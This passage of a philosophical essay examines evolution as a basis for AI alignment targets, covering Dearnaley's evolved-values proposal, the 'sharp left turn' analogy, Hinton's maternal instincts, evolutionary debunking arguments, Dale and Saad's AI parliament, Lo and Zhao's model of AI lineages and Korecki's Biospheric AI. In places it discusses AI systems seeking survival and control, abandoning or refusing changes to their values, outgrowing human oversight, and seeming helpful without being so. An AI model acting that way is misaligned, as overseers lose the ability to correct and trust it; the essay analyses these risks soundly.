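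Dearnaley's most important shift between senses concerns the moral weight of AI. His conclusion is doubtful in the descriptive sense, because he says it conflicts with present-day people's intuitions. So he moves to the fitness sense, and then imagines future humans who have evolved alongside aligned AI and find talk of AI rights confused. When he calls it morally justified to control untrustworthy AI, he is describing what a society like theirs would think. But the people who have to make the decision are alive today and don't share that society's intuitions.

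Dearnaley also moves from claims about evolutionary fitness to advice. He says people should avoid misplaced sympathy for AI in the sense that an immune system "should" fight infection, and then recommends that his readers avoid it. When a commenter accused him of hiding a moral claim, he replied that the advice is conditional on not wanting everyone to die, a condition he thinks about 99.9 percent of people meet.

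That is a fair defence, but it rests the proposal on a different premise, that nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. This shared preference would support the same advice even if nobody knew about natural selection. In an earlier post, *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, Dearnaley was more open about wanting to give evolved organisms "a privileged role in ethics".

### Serving fitness or serving desires

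Dearnaley's argument that AI is part of our extended phenotype, as a dam is part of a beaver's, treats the engineering and evolutionary standards for a good tool as the same. These standards can conflict. A contraceptive pill is an excellent tool by engineering standards but a terrible one by evolutionary standards, because it reduces the number of its users' descendants.

He therefore has to choose between what selection favoured and the desires it produced. He defines human values by the desires, but his case against moral weight relies on fitness. Sotala's earlier proposal in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* avoids this conflict by identifying human values with mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how much reward to expect. That definition depends on how brains work now, so an AI could apply it without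 knowing what any desire evolved for.

Birth rates show how far human desires have diverged from evolutionary fitness. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives a global average of 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that humanity has probably fallen below replacement, the birth rate at which each generation just replaces the last. Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that they put global replacement at about 2.20, above the usual 2.1, because of child mortality in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years earlier than the UN does. They blame modern life in general for making a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. Marginal Revolution's *The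 Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests birth control as a further cause, with a delayed effect.

An AI adviser on population could respond in three ways, depending on its target.

If the target is as many copies of human genes as possible, falling birth rates are a disaster and contraception is one of the causes. Mild measures probably wouldn't be enough. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate fell to 0.87 births per woman in 2025. Geruso and Spears (2026) find in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that such policies can shift births from year to year without much changing how many children women have over their lives. The adviser would soon consider more extreme measures, such as banning contraception or building billions of artificial wombs.

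If the target is the survival of the species, the problem is far less urgent. Suppose women have 1.5 children each and replacement is 2.1. Each generation is then about 71 percent as large as the last, and a population of 9 billion would take about 27 generations, or roughly 800 years, to fall to a million. An adviser could monitor the trend without interfering with contraception.

Very small groups, however, may need higher birth rates to survive. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, modelled the descendants of a single couple, whose line ends if any generation has no males or no females. They estimated that avoiding extinction requires about 2.7 children per woman. With an average of 2.1, 94 of 100 simulated lines died out within twenty generations. They see no immediate danger for large populations, but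 an adviser intent on preserving the species might press for big families if only a few dozen people survived in a bunker.

If the target is to satisfy evolved desires, the adviser would make contraception easy to get and help people who want children but can't conceive or can't afford them. People's choices would then determine whether the population grew or shrank.

Dearnaley's phrase "more evolved" makes this last policy unclear. With reliable contraception, enjoying sex no longer leads to many children, so selection would tend to favour people who want children for their own sake. An AI that served the desires people would have after fully adapting to modern life might therefore push people today towards large families they don't want.

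### Are humans aligned with evolution?

Writers on AI safety often use contraception as a warning. In Nate Soares's version, evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive fitness alone, but it produced hunger, lust and other urges that led to offspring in the conditions of the time. When humans became clever enough to understand fitness, they invented condoms instead of pursuing it. Developers who train an AI on behaviour they like could similarly end up with a system that has different goals, and find out only when its abilities suddenly increase, a moment Soares calls the "sharp left turn".

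Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks the example proves the opposite. Measured by copies of their genes, humans are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical species of great ape. It doesn't matter that many individuals have no children, since the species has done so well. He also argues that if intelligence usually turned species away from reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier clever species that died out. This argument is weak, because the absence of ruins may only mean that few species ever became clever enough to build anything.

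Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has also doubted the warning. She agrees that people who cared about spreading their genes would now be raising families of fifty. But she thinks selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas and rocks as well as genes. By that measure, she argues, humanity is doing astonishingly well, because it has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. Critics replied that selection within a population can favour individuals who are driving the whole group to extinction. They added that survival helps with almost any goal, so humans' efforts to survive are weak evidence that they have inherited evolution's goal.

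A commenter called TekhneMakre gave Cannell an example that separates relative success from total numbers. A gene gives its carriers a small advantage over non-carriers but makes everyone in the population reproduce less. As an illustration, suppose organisms reproduce by copying themselves and a fraction p of them carry the gene. Non-carriers leave 1.2 − 0.4p offspring each, and carriers always leave 10 percent more. When the gene is rare, carriers leave about 1.32 offspring and non-carriers about 1.2, so the gene spreads. Once everyone has it, each organism leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks by 12 percent per generation.

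Cannell answered that groups compete too, so selection among groups works against genes like this. His critics thought that most selection happens within populations, and that treating a large population as the goal all along is hindsight. They have the better of it as an account of how genes spread, but the dispute is also about which goal to ascribe to a process that has no intentions:

| Goal ascribed to evolution | How humans are doing |
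|---|---|
| Each person's genes gain a larger share of the next generation | Badly, since many people could have more children and choose not to |
| There are as many copies of human genes as possible | Very well so far, though the population may peak within decades |
| The species lasts | Too early to tell |
| Whatever can persist does persist | Well, if humanity or something it makes spreads through space |

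The warning about AI holds whichever row is right, because it depends only on the fact that selection rewarded one thing, people came to want others, and the two diverged when conditions changed. Cannell's reply shows that such a divergence needn't lead to catastrophe. But AI developers want to achieve or avoid particular outcomes, so they can't wait to see what their systems bring about and then pick a measure by which it counts as success.

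### Tribes, dominance and disagreement

Commenters on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* questioned whether evolved desires are safe to serve even when an AI has identified them correctly. One said that people evolved to favour their own tribe, and that equal concern for everyone is "a late and strange development". Dearnaley agreed that this was true on the savannah, but he thinks that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, an intelligent person should count the whole species, plus its pets, as their tribe. The commenter replied that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now.

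Dearnaley gives a good reason to care about everyone, but no reason to think humans evolved to do so. An AI that studied human evolution would presumably find both fairness and loyalty to one's own group, and someone would have to tell it which to extend to all of humanity. Calling tribalism maladaptive doesn't settle that choice, since conquerors have sometimes left many descendants.

The same commenter pointed out that human values include ambition and a taste for dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI. Dearnaley accepts that an AI shouldn't copy human motives. A model trained on human writing learns to imitate people's survival instinct, and he wants alignment training to remove it. An aligned AI would uphold every human's right not to be killed without claiming that right for itself. This addresses the AI's ambitions but not its users'. The desires to rule and to be free are both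 products of evolution, and Dearnaley has to rely on humans' evolved sense of fairness to restrain the desire to rule.

Another problem, which the commenter raised first, is that human values conflict every day. Dearnaley replied that he means only the values that the great majority share, and that his definition doesn't cover the rest. Some apparent disagreements might follow a common rule. For example, if people who grow up in danger reliably put more weight on social cohesion, that tendency could be an adaptation, and the definition would include it. But he admitted that he hadn't specified what to do if 2 to 4 percent of people have genes that give them different values. The commenter answered that anyone can enjoy flowers without a vote, but that politics suggests a split closer to half and half on values that require a common policy. The definition gives the least help on questions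 that divide people, which are mostly what a government consults an adviser about.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern machine learning possible, wants to give AI systems a different product of evolution, "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that AI systems able to act on their own would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He proposed maternal instincts as a remedy, and said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

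He had a specific mechanism in mind. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he says a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones affect her, and she gets "lots of rewards for being nice to the baby". He wants developers to build AI that cares about people in the same way.

Hinton's idea is to give AI a trait that evolution produced, without regard to why selection favoured it. Maternal care spread because children carry their mothers' genes, and an AI has no genes to share. Dearnaley observes that nothing could evolve to serve an unrelated species while completely sacrificing its own interests. But developers may be able to train what couldn't evolve, so the lack of kinship is no objection to the idea.

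An AI's lack of a body might make maternal instinct hard to copy. illuminem describes how hormones and changes in the brain turn adults who avoid infants into adults who can't resist caring for them, and TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's criticism that maternal instincts are bound up with this chemistry. That counts against copying the mechanism in detail, though a different mechanism might have the same effect. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, preferred simple built-in guardrails such as "submission to humans" and "empathy".

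Developers would also have to decide which parts of motherhood to copy. Mothers usually put their own children ahead of other people's, which would be unfair in an AI that serves everyone. They also overrule small children for the children's own good, which most adults would not welcome from an AI. Both habits evolved along with maternal tenderness, so developers would need an idea of good care that doesn't come from evolution to decide which traits to copy.

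Hinton has also asked whether the instinct would last. In 2025 he expected most AI mothers to keep it, because they wouldn't want people to die. He returned to the comparison in October 2026 at a science festival in Tenerife, and ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts the caring mother he described with an obedient assistant. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned whether developers could make a protective disposition that persisted in a system able to rewrite its own code. Contraception suggests that the instinct could fail even if the system never rewrote it, since people kept their desire for sex but found a way to avoid its usual result. An AI that couldn't bear to hear people cry might likewise keep that instinct but avoid hearing them instead of helping.

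## Whether evolution discredits the values it gave us

Dearnaley studies the evolution of human values to find out what they are. Several philosophers think this evolutionary history gives people a reason to stop trusting those values.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The pill would have produced this belief even if Australia had no native baobabs, so you have no reason to hold it until you find better evidence. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia.

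In a debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. Its premises are that selection shaped some or all of our values and that selection doesn't track moral truth. Any biological anchor needs a bridge premise such as "it is good that humanity survives". If selection would have made people believe this whether or not it was true, the premise may be no better supported than the belief about baobabs.

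### Joyce's argument and Street's dilemma

Joyce made his case in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). On Dale and Saad's summary, it goes roughly like this:

1. People make moral judgements because of an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation.
2. This history explains their moral beliefs without mentioning any moral truths.
3. So moral truths do no work in explaining why anyone believes in them.
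4. Beliefs that we can fully explain in this way are unjustified.
5. So moral beliefs are unjustified.

The first premise is a claim about prehistory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether our capacity to be guided by norms is an adaptation or a product of culture. But a cultural origin might not weaken the argument much. If norms spread because the groups that had them prospered, that would also explain moral beliefs without appealing to moral truths.

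Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, has a narrower target. Realists about value hold that some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. Her argument is a dilemma for them:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Either this influence is related to the independent truths about value or it isn't.
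3. If it isn't, our values could match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of them are probably wrong.
4. If it is, then selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists have no acceptable account of how evolution and value are related.

Joyce concludes that moral beliefs lack justification. Street finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, and concludes that we should give up realism instead.

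Her evidence for the first premise is what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone thinks they have reason to scream at something because it is purple. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food. Street doesn't claim that genes produce moral judgements directly. She thinks selection shaped simpler inclinations, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that people later built judgements on top of them, so different inclinations would have led to different judgements. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that circumstances sometimes called for killing another man's children, and women might not hold it against them. She presents this as reasonable speculation, and makes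 the rest of her argument conditional on its being roughly right.

Street argues that if selection and moral truth are unrelated, as some realists say, our values would match the truth only by chance, just as a boat left to the wind and tides would reach Bermuda only by chance. Realists can reply that people are able to reflect on their values and correct them, but people can only assess one value in the light of others. If selection distorted all the values they started with, the values they use to judge the rest are distorted too.

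The other option is that selection favoured people who could see moral truths. Street calls this the "tracking account" and compares it with the "adaptive link account", on which a value is useful because of the behaviour it causes. Someone who feels that her children need protecting protects them, and so leaves more descendants, whether or not her judgement is true. Street thinks this explanation is simpler, and also clearer, because it is easy to see why an animal needs to know about fires and predators, but not why it would need to know about irreducible moral facts. She adds that it explains more. People readily favour their own group over outsiders, and many now think this bias is wrong. They can't explain it as the perception of a moral truth, as the tracking account would, but the adaptive link account can explain it by the advantages of helping relatives and allies. *Rescuing Tracking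 Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends tracking and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed.

### Debunking some values and sparing others

Joyce and Street offer global arguments, which apply to a whole domain such as morality. Local arguments try to discredit particular values and leave others standing. Dale and Saad list several:

| Who argues it | Values under suspicion | Values that survive |
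|---|---|---|
| Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer | Egoism | Impartial concern for everyone |
| Joshua Greene | Duties and rights that hold whatever the results | Judging acts by their consequences |
| François Jaquet | Giving animals less weight because of their species | Concern for animals that ignores species |

De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that selection readily explains why people put themselves first, but that caring equally about every stranger looks like a poor way to leave descendants. They conclude that something else must explain why some people accept impartial benevolence, and that these people may have reasoned their way to it.

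It is hard to stop a local debunking argument from spreading to the values it was meant to spare. Impartial benevolence tells people to promote everyone's well-being, and selection strongly influenced what people find pleasant or painful. Concern for strangers may also be an extension of sympathies that first evolved towards relatives. A local debunker has to show that reasoning contributed something that selection didn't supply, which Street denies in her remark about contaminated tools. Local arguments are still more useful for someone choosing an AI's values, because they can favour one target over another, whereas an argument that makes every value equally suspect gives no reason to exchange one for another.

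### Three ways to resist

One common response is that the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, sets it out. If Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it is much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Suppose that someone who has fallen ill after eating a red berry takes this as a reason to believe that the next red berry is dangerous. Selection would favour people who reason like this because they eat fewer poisonous berries, and a fact about what counts as good evidence seems no easier to perceive than a moral one. Yet a debunking argument depends on such facts, because it assumes that people ought to drop a belief when they learn that its cause was insensitive to the truth.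 This is a serious problem for the global arguments, but less of a problem for a local argument that takes ordinary standards of evidence for granted.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists have something to explain, namely why our beliefs about value should correlate with truths that don't depend on us. Two clocks can agree although neither affects the other, if the same person set them both. Enoch proposes that survival does something similar for beliefs and truths about value:

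1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that help them to survive.
3. So it pushed them towards beliefs that favour something which is in fact good.
4. So their beliefs and the independent truths tend to match, though neither causes the other.

Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, with survival as the third factor. If its first premise is true, the match is not a coincidence. But that premise is itself a belief about value, and one of those that selection is most likely to have produced. Someone who took the baobab pill could similarly argue that baobabs are native to Australia, that the pill makes people believe this, and that the pill is therefore reliable.

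Enoch can answer that nobody checks a source of belief without already relying on some beliefs. People test their eyesight, for example, partly by looking at things. This is a fair defence of someone who already accepts that survival is good and wants to know how she could have been lucky enough to get it right. But it doesn't support someone who wants to use Enoch's explanation to establish that survival is good. A defender of a biological anchor needs to establish this, and Enoch assumes it. The anchor also needs a stronger premise, because an AI adviser knowing only that survival is somewhat good couldn't work out whether a one-percentage-point increase in its probability outweighs relieving a billion people of illness and poverty.

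Street's own solution is to deny that values are independent of us. She mentions constructivism, the view that a claim about someone's reasons is true if that person would accept it in "reflective equilibrium", the state people reach by adjusting their judgements until they fit together. On this view, evolution supplied many of the attitudes people start from, and the truths about value depend on those attitudes, so a rough match between them doesn't require luck. Dale and Saad compare value, understood this way, to etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about table manners, because the facts about manners depend on what people accept.

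A drawback of constructivism is that a person whose cruel values fit together perfectly makes no mistake in holding them, and neither would the lion-like humans who approve of infanticide. Constructivism also doesn't guarantee that evidence about evolution will leave all our present values intact. In Dale and Saad's example, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief on reflection if she knew all the facts, including some about how the belief evolved. Evidence about evolution is therefore evidence against her belief even if constructivism is true.

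### What happens to "our survival is good"

Street's examples concern a person's own life and family. Selection explains those attachments well, but it explains less directly why anyone cares about the species, since traits don't spread by benefiting a species. People probably extended their concern for themselves and their relatives to larger groups and eventually to everyone. The belief that humanity ought to continue is still open to suspicion. If human survival were bad on balance, for instance because of the suffering people inflict on other animals, ancestors who loved life and their children would still have left more descendants, and many of those descendants would still hold that belief.

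If there is a moral standard independent of evolution, defenders of an anchor have to show that human survival meets it, and they can't do so by pointing out that valuing survival is natural. Hou and Green's argument that all other values depend on survival doesn't avoid the problem, because selection helped to shape those values too. The same problem arises for survival's rivals. The welfare policy depends on the belief that illness and hunger are bad, and animals that avoided illness and hunger also left more descendants. A global debunking argument therefore weakens the case for both policies and gives the adviser no reason to prefer either, but a local argument might favor one of them. If Jaquet is right, the adviser should give more weight to each policy's effects on other animals. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, concern for everyone's welfare is better supported than a special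 attachment to ourselves.

Some defenders of an anchor would deny that any such independent standard exists. If a pill makes you believe you like liquorice by making you like it, learning about the pill gives you no reason to doubt the belief. Dearnaley's proposal to align AI with evolved preferences is similarly safe from debunking, because it requires only that people have those preferences.

Such a defender's other claims depend on what they think makes survival good. One answer is that people's attitudes do. Street discusses a proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton on which, roughly, a person's good is whatever she would want to want if she were fully informed. If Ann would then want to want a long life, a long life is part of her good, though it would stop being so if her attitudes changed enough. An AI system built on this idea would have to find out what people want on reflection.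 Evolution would help explain why they want it, but wouldn't justify overriding it.

Another answer is that goodness is a matter of survival, as water is H₂O, whatever anyone's attitudes are. That brings back an independent standard, so Street's dilemma now applies to the identification of goodness with survival. The defender has to explain how evolved creatures identified goodness with the correct natural fact, when other creatures might have identified it with a different one. A defender could also define "good" as "favoured by selection". No discovery about selection could then show that the claim was false, but a male langur's killing of infants would count as good, and nobody would have a reason to promote goodness of that kind.

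### Choosing and keeping an alignment target

Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter to AI developers even if they are unsound, because they affect how confident anyone should be in a moral view. Suppose an adviser is 70 percent confident in a theory on which the survival policy is better by 10 units, and 30 percent confident in one on which the welfare policy is better by 20. Multiplying confidence by what is at stake gives 7 for survival and 6 for welfare. If a debunking argument lowers the adviser's confidence in the first theory to 55 percent and raises its confidence in the second to 45 percent, the figures become 5.5 and 9, which favours the welfare policy. Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, the adviser follows whichever theory it finds most credible, so it would choose survival both times. Multiplying confidence by stakes is less exact than it looks, because it requires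 a common scale for the stakes in two different moral theories, and nobody knows how to construct one.

Dale and Saad distinguish four kinds of alignment target and find that debunking can affect all of them:

| Kind of target | Example | Possible effect of debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | What humans prefer | People may prefer an AI to discount preferences with a suspect origin |
| Procedural | The result of a vote | It may change who gets a vote, or which procedure seems fair |
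| Direct normative | Benefiting all sentient beings | It may weaken the case for the value itself |
| Indirect normative | Whatever the true moral theory recommends | A global argument also undermines the choice of this criterion |

For example, people might exclude digital minds from a vote because of a bias that evolved when humans could cooperate only with other humans. Dale and Saad think such an exclusion may be unjustified.

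A capable AI system may also come across debunking arguments by itself and change its values in response. Developers could try to remove the arguments from its training data, but the premises appear throughout biology and philosophy, and a system that noticed the gap might infer that someone was hiding a good reason to change its values. Training it to accept some debunking arguments is also risky. A system that has rightly learned to distrust tribal prejudice might then reject the special importance of friends and family. It might also apply the same reasoning to its own values, since it would know that humans had selected them and that humans often influence others without much regard for truth.

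Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because humans can correct a system that is slow to improve, whereas a powerful system that wrongly abandons its values could do irreversible harm. They suggest an AI parliament, in which developers would build several AI systems with very different outlooks and let the group act only when most or all members agreed. If an argument persuaded only one member, the group would then usually not act. As a toy test, they imagine three copies of GPT-4, adjusted to argue as a utilitarian, a believer in duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The testers give them fabricated evidence of a suspect evolutionary origin for the belief that early death is bad. The three then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If the killing requires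 consensus, one vote against it is enough for the group to pass the test.

The proposal depends on the members making different mistakes. Three copies of one model share nearly all their training, so an argument that misleads one may well mislead the others, whatever roles they play. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that inaction is dangerous in some settings, such as driving on a motorway. The proposal seems better suited to advising a government, because a divided parliament would leave the choice between survival and welfare to the people who have to live with it.

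### Facts about cooperation

The tracking account would be much stronger if moral facts could affect people's lives the way fires and predators do. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, argue that some of them can, because they are facts about what makes cooperation work. A group whose members share food fairly and punish bullies will keep the benefits of cooperation longer than one whose members don't, whatever anyone thinks about it.

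They describe two ways in which selection could have made people sensitive to such facts. First, people choose whom to cooperate with, and the surest way to get a reputation for being trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Second, as human societies became more complicated, people could no longer settle every question about property, work and family case by case. They came to rely on standard expectations and to resent anyone who broke them, so people benefited from learning these expectations and taking them seriously. On this view, moral truths are rules that belong to one of the best available sets of rules, those that would produce large benefits from cooperation and distribute them well enough for the arrangement to last.

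Sterelny and Fraser think evolution debunks religion, because people would have believed in gods whether or not there were any. They also think religious belief affects behaviour only while believers are unaware of its evolved function. Moral beliefs can still influence behaviour once their function is known, since someone can know that promises support cooperation and still keep them. But they call their vindication of morality "at most partial". Some norms evolved merely to coordinate people, like the steps of a dance, and others may have served to distinguish insiders from outsiders. They compare moral thinking to traditional astronomy, which guided people successfully even though it was wrong about what the stars are.

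This is the most promising answer to Street, but it doesn't support human survival as a target. Future generations can't repay anyone or choose their partners among us, so facts about cooperation within a living group are little help in deciding whether there should be any. The account doesn't explain why cooperation is good when it isn't good for everybody either, as when a raiding party cooperates. Sterelny and Fraser also accept that no single set of norms is best, because the best set depends on a group's size and way of life, and because a larger total benefit may have to be weighed against a fairer distribution. An adviser that knew all the facts about cooperation would still have to choose between total benefit and fairness.

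### Would AI systems evolve a morality like ours?

If morality is a good solution to the problems of living together, AI systems might arrive at it too. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately because both have to move through water. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, uses this comparison to explain how AI systems could come to share human values. They would first absorb moral patterns from human writing and from training, then keep those values because such values suit any intelligent beings that need to cooperate. She presents this as a possibility that depends on several conditions, not as a prediction.

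One condition is that cooperation must remain useful to the AI systems. Sekatskaya's example of a norm that any social species would probably adopt is a rule against killing members of one's own group, but that rule protects humans only if the AI systems count them as members. Another difficulty is that an advanced system might be able to delete its moral sense. Sekatskaya answers by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. She argues that people would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward and knew that evolution made them care. She thinks an AI that truly identified with its moral values would likewise refuse to delete them, but only if humans stopped forcing values on it and gave it legal rights.

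The example shows that people can learn where a value came from and still keep it, but not that the value is correct or that convergence is likely. An AI that wholeheartedly despised humans would have just as much reason to refuse a pill that would make it compassionate.

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao approach the question with a mathematical model. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao treat a family of AI models as a lineage whose running copies compete for resources. Each copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans or spends everything on producing more copies. They call the service "alignment", so in their model the word means costly help, and implies nothing about moral beliefs. Humans reward a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one, by mistake, with probability 1 − s. In normal times the reward is worth a fraction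 B of what a copy usually produces. They also help copies to recover from failures, with the same accuracy. Let r be the difference between the two probabilities:

r = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

If r is greater than zero, selection favours copies that always help when

rB ≥ c

This closely resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human rewards in place of relatedness (r). Suppose helping costs 0.10 and the reward (B) is 0.15. If humans identify helpful copies correctly 90 percent of the time, r is 0.8 and rB is 0.12, which exceeds the cost, so selection favours full alignment. At 80 percent accuracy, rB is 0.09, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't. If humans can't tell the difference at all, r is zero and selection favours not helping, however large the reward.

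Even when the inequality fails, selection may favour helping some of the time, as insurance. Copies in a lineage share software and hardware, so one failure can disable them all, and humans may prefer to restore the helpful ones. Let p be the probability of such a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and let h be the AI's capacity to restore itself divided by the humans' capacity to restore it. If humans offer restoration but no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

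f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is greater than one. With p at 0.02, c at 0.10, perfect accuracy and no ability to self-restore, f is 20 percent. It falls to zero if human accuracy drops to about 86 percent, or if accuracy stays perfect but the AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of the humans'.

Partial alignment may also be too little for humans to survive. If AI can outgrow humanity without human help, humans survive in the model only when f exceeds a further threshold. That threshold is one half, far above 20 percent, if helpful activity benefits human population growth as much as selfish activity harms it and AI's influence increases without limit as AI becomes more abundant. When f is below one half, the human population shrinks towards zero. An AI that depends entirely on humans for repairs can't drive them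 to extinction in this model, because it would collapse as they declined.

The conditions that favour alignment can also disappear. AI lineages may devote resources to repairing themselves, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort but benefits even people who don't check, so fewer people may do it. And if checks are imperfect, heavy penalties can favour systems that only look helpful. Lo and Zhao assume a simple relationship between AI activity and human population growth, so these results are better read as a list of things that could go wrong than as a forecast.

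The inequality also works for any behaviour that humans choose to reward. If they rewarded flattery accurately and generously enough, selection would favour flattery.

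## Protecting the biosphere: Korecki's Biospheric AI

Most of the targets discussed so far put humans first. Some writers think this is a mistake, because an AI that gives people what they want may help them destroy the living world they depend on. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites surveys in which only 16 to 26 percent of AI ethics guidelines explicitly addressed non-human life, environmental sustainability or ecosystems.

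In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024) proposes that AI should protect the biosphere, which he defines as all life on Earth "understood as fundamentally co-dependent, co-evolving and intertwined". He requires only that AI not harm the biosphere, not that it make the biosphere flourish, because he thinks it is much easier to tell what damages the biosphere than what would help it.

### Humans as organs

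Korecki compares humans in the biosphere to organs in a body. Organs depend on one another, so damage to one can harm another, and damage to the whole body eventually harms them all. People likewise depend on other living things for oxygen, water and food. From this he draws his central thesis, "Harming the biosphere harms humans."

The comparison supports a weaker claim. A surgeon can remove an appendix without hurting the heart, and the extinction of a rare flower on an uninhabited island might never affect anyone. Korecki partly deals with this by defining harm to the biosphere narrowly, as breaking the cycles that sustain life or destroying living systems on a large scale, beyond their ability to regenerate. Death in itself doesn't count, because organisms constantly kill and eat each other. Harm in this narrower sense very probably would hurt people, but the thesis then no longer covers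 smaller losses such as the flower.

The comparison doesn't give the biosphere a purpose either, because it is disputed whether selection shaped the biosphere in anything like the way it shaped hearts.

### Two derivations of the rule

Korecki derives his rule twice. The first derivation is consequentialist, meaning that it judges acts by their results:

1. AI should not harm humans.
2. Harming the biosphere harms humans.
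3. So AI should not harm the biosphere.

Korecki acknowledges that this argument is anthropocentric. All its moral force comes from the first premise. He assumes this premise, noting that religious and secular codes have contained it for centuries. The argument therefore protects nature only as far as harming it hurts people. If draining a malarial marsh destroyed a habitat, saved lives and hurt nobody, the argument would give an AI no reason to spare the marsh.

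The second derivation is deontological, meaning it treats some acts as wrong whatever their results. Korecki argues that if the biosphere has moral rights, then harming it is wrong in itself. This is the only part of his case that doesn't rest on human interests, and it depends entirely on the premise about rights, which he leaves as an "if". Even biocentrism, the view that every organism counts for its own sake, doesn't imply that the biosphere as a whole has rights.

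In case the biosphere has no rights, Korecki also applies Kant's test. If everyone damaged the biosphere, human life would become impossible, and so would moral action. Jonas's objection to the test applies here too, so Korecki needs the further premise that human life ought to continue. He also appeals to duties towards present and future generations, but these are again duties to people. Finally, he argues that people often harm the biosphere for profit, and that such motives can't be moral. But bakers also work for profit, so the motive can't be what makes the damage wrong.

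### The savannah and the algae

Korecki explains harm more formally as any significant reduction in the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming", and more simply as a reduction in the number of living beings the biosphere can support. He presents these as two versions of one idea, but a change can count as harm under one and not the other.

Suppose a government owns a savannah and has three plans for it. It could leave the land alone, flood it with shallow ponds that grow algae for fuel, or plough it for grain. Biologists count every organism, down to single cells, and arrive at these invented figures:

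| | Savannah | Algal ponds | Grain farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms, compared with the savannah | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Species | 3,000 | 60 | 200 |
| People fed by the land | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Forty of the savannah's species live nowhere else, so they would die out under either of the other plans.

The ponds are best if we measure by the number of living beings. Korecki's rule only forbids harm, so an AI using this measure would be free to build them. An AI using the same measure with the more ambitious goal of helping the biosphere flourish would have to build them. Korecki would surely object that the ponds destroy an ecosystem that couldn't regenerate, but that objection relies on a different measure of harm.

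He might instead leave microbes out of the count, and then the savannah would probably rank first. But he would need a reason to exclude them, because microbes do much of the recycling of carbon and nitrogen and so matter more than giraffes to the cycles Korecki wants to protect.

The measure based on future possibilities seems to favour the savannah, because a later government could still dig the ponds but nobody could bring back the forty species. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value", and it is one of the three main themes of the training texts described in *Teach reality, not ethics*. But the answer depends on how far ahead one looks. The extinction of the dinosaurs ended many possibilities, and over the following millions of years it opened up many others for mammals. To guide an AI, the measure would have to specify which possibilities count and over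 what period.

The savannah also scores higher on number of species, while the grain farm scores higher on food supply. Ecologists and agronomists can fill in every row of the table, but they can't tell from the figures which row to judge by. Someone might choose the species row because they think species are irreplaceable, or the food row because they think feeding hungry people matters more. These are judgements about what is worth protecting. If an AI's makers only tell it not to harm the biosphere, they leave that judgement to whoever defines "harm".

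### Could such an AI turn on people?

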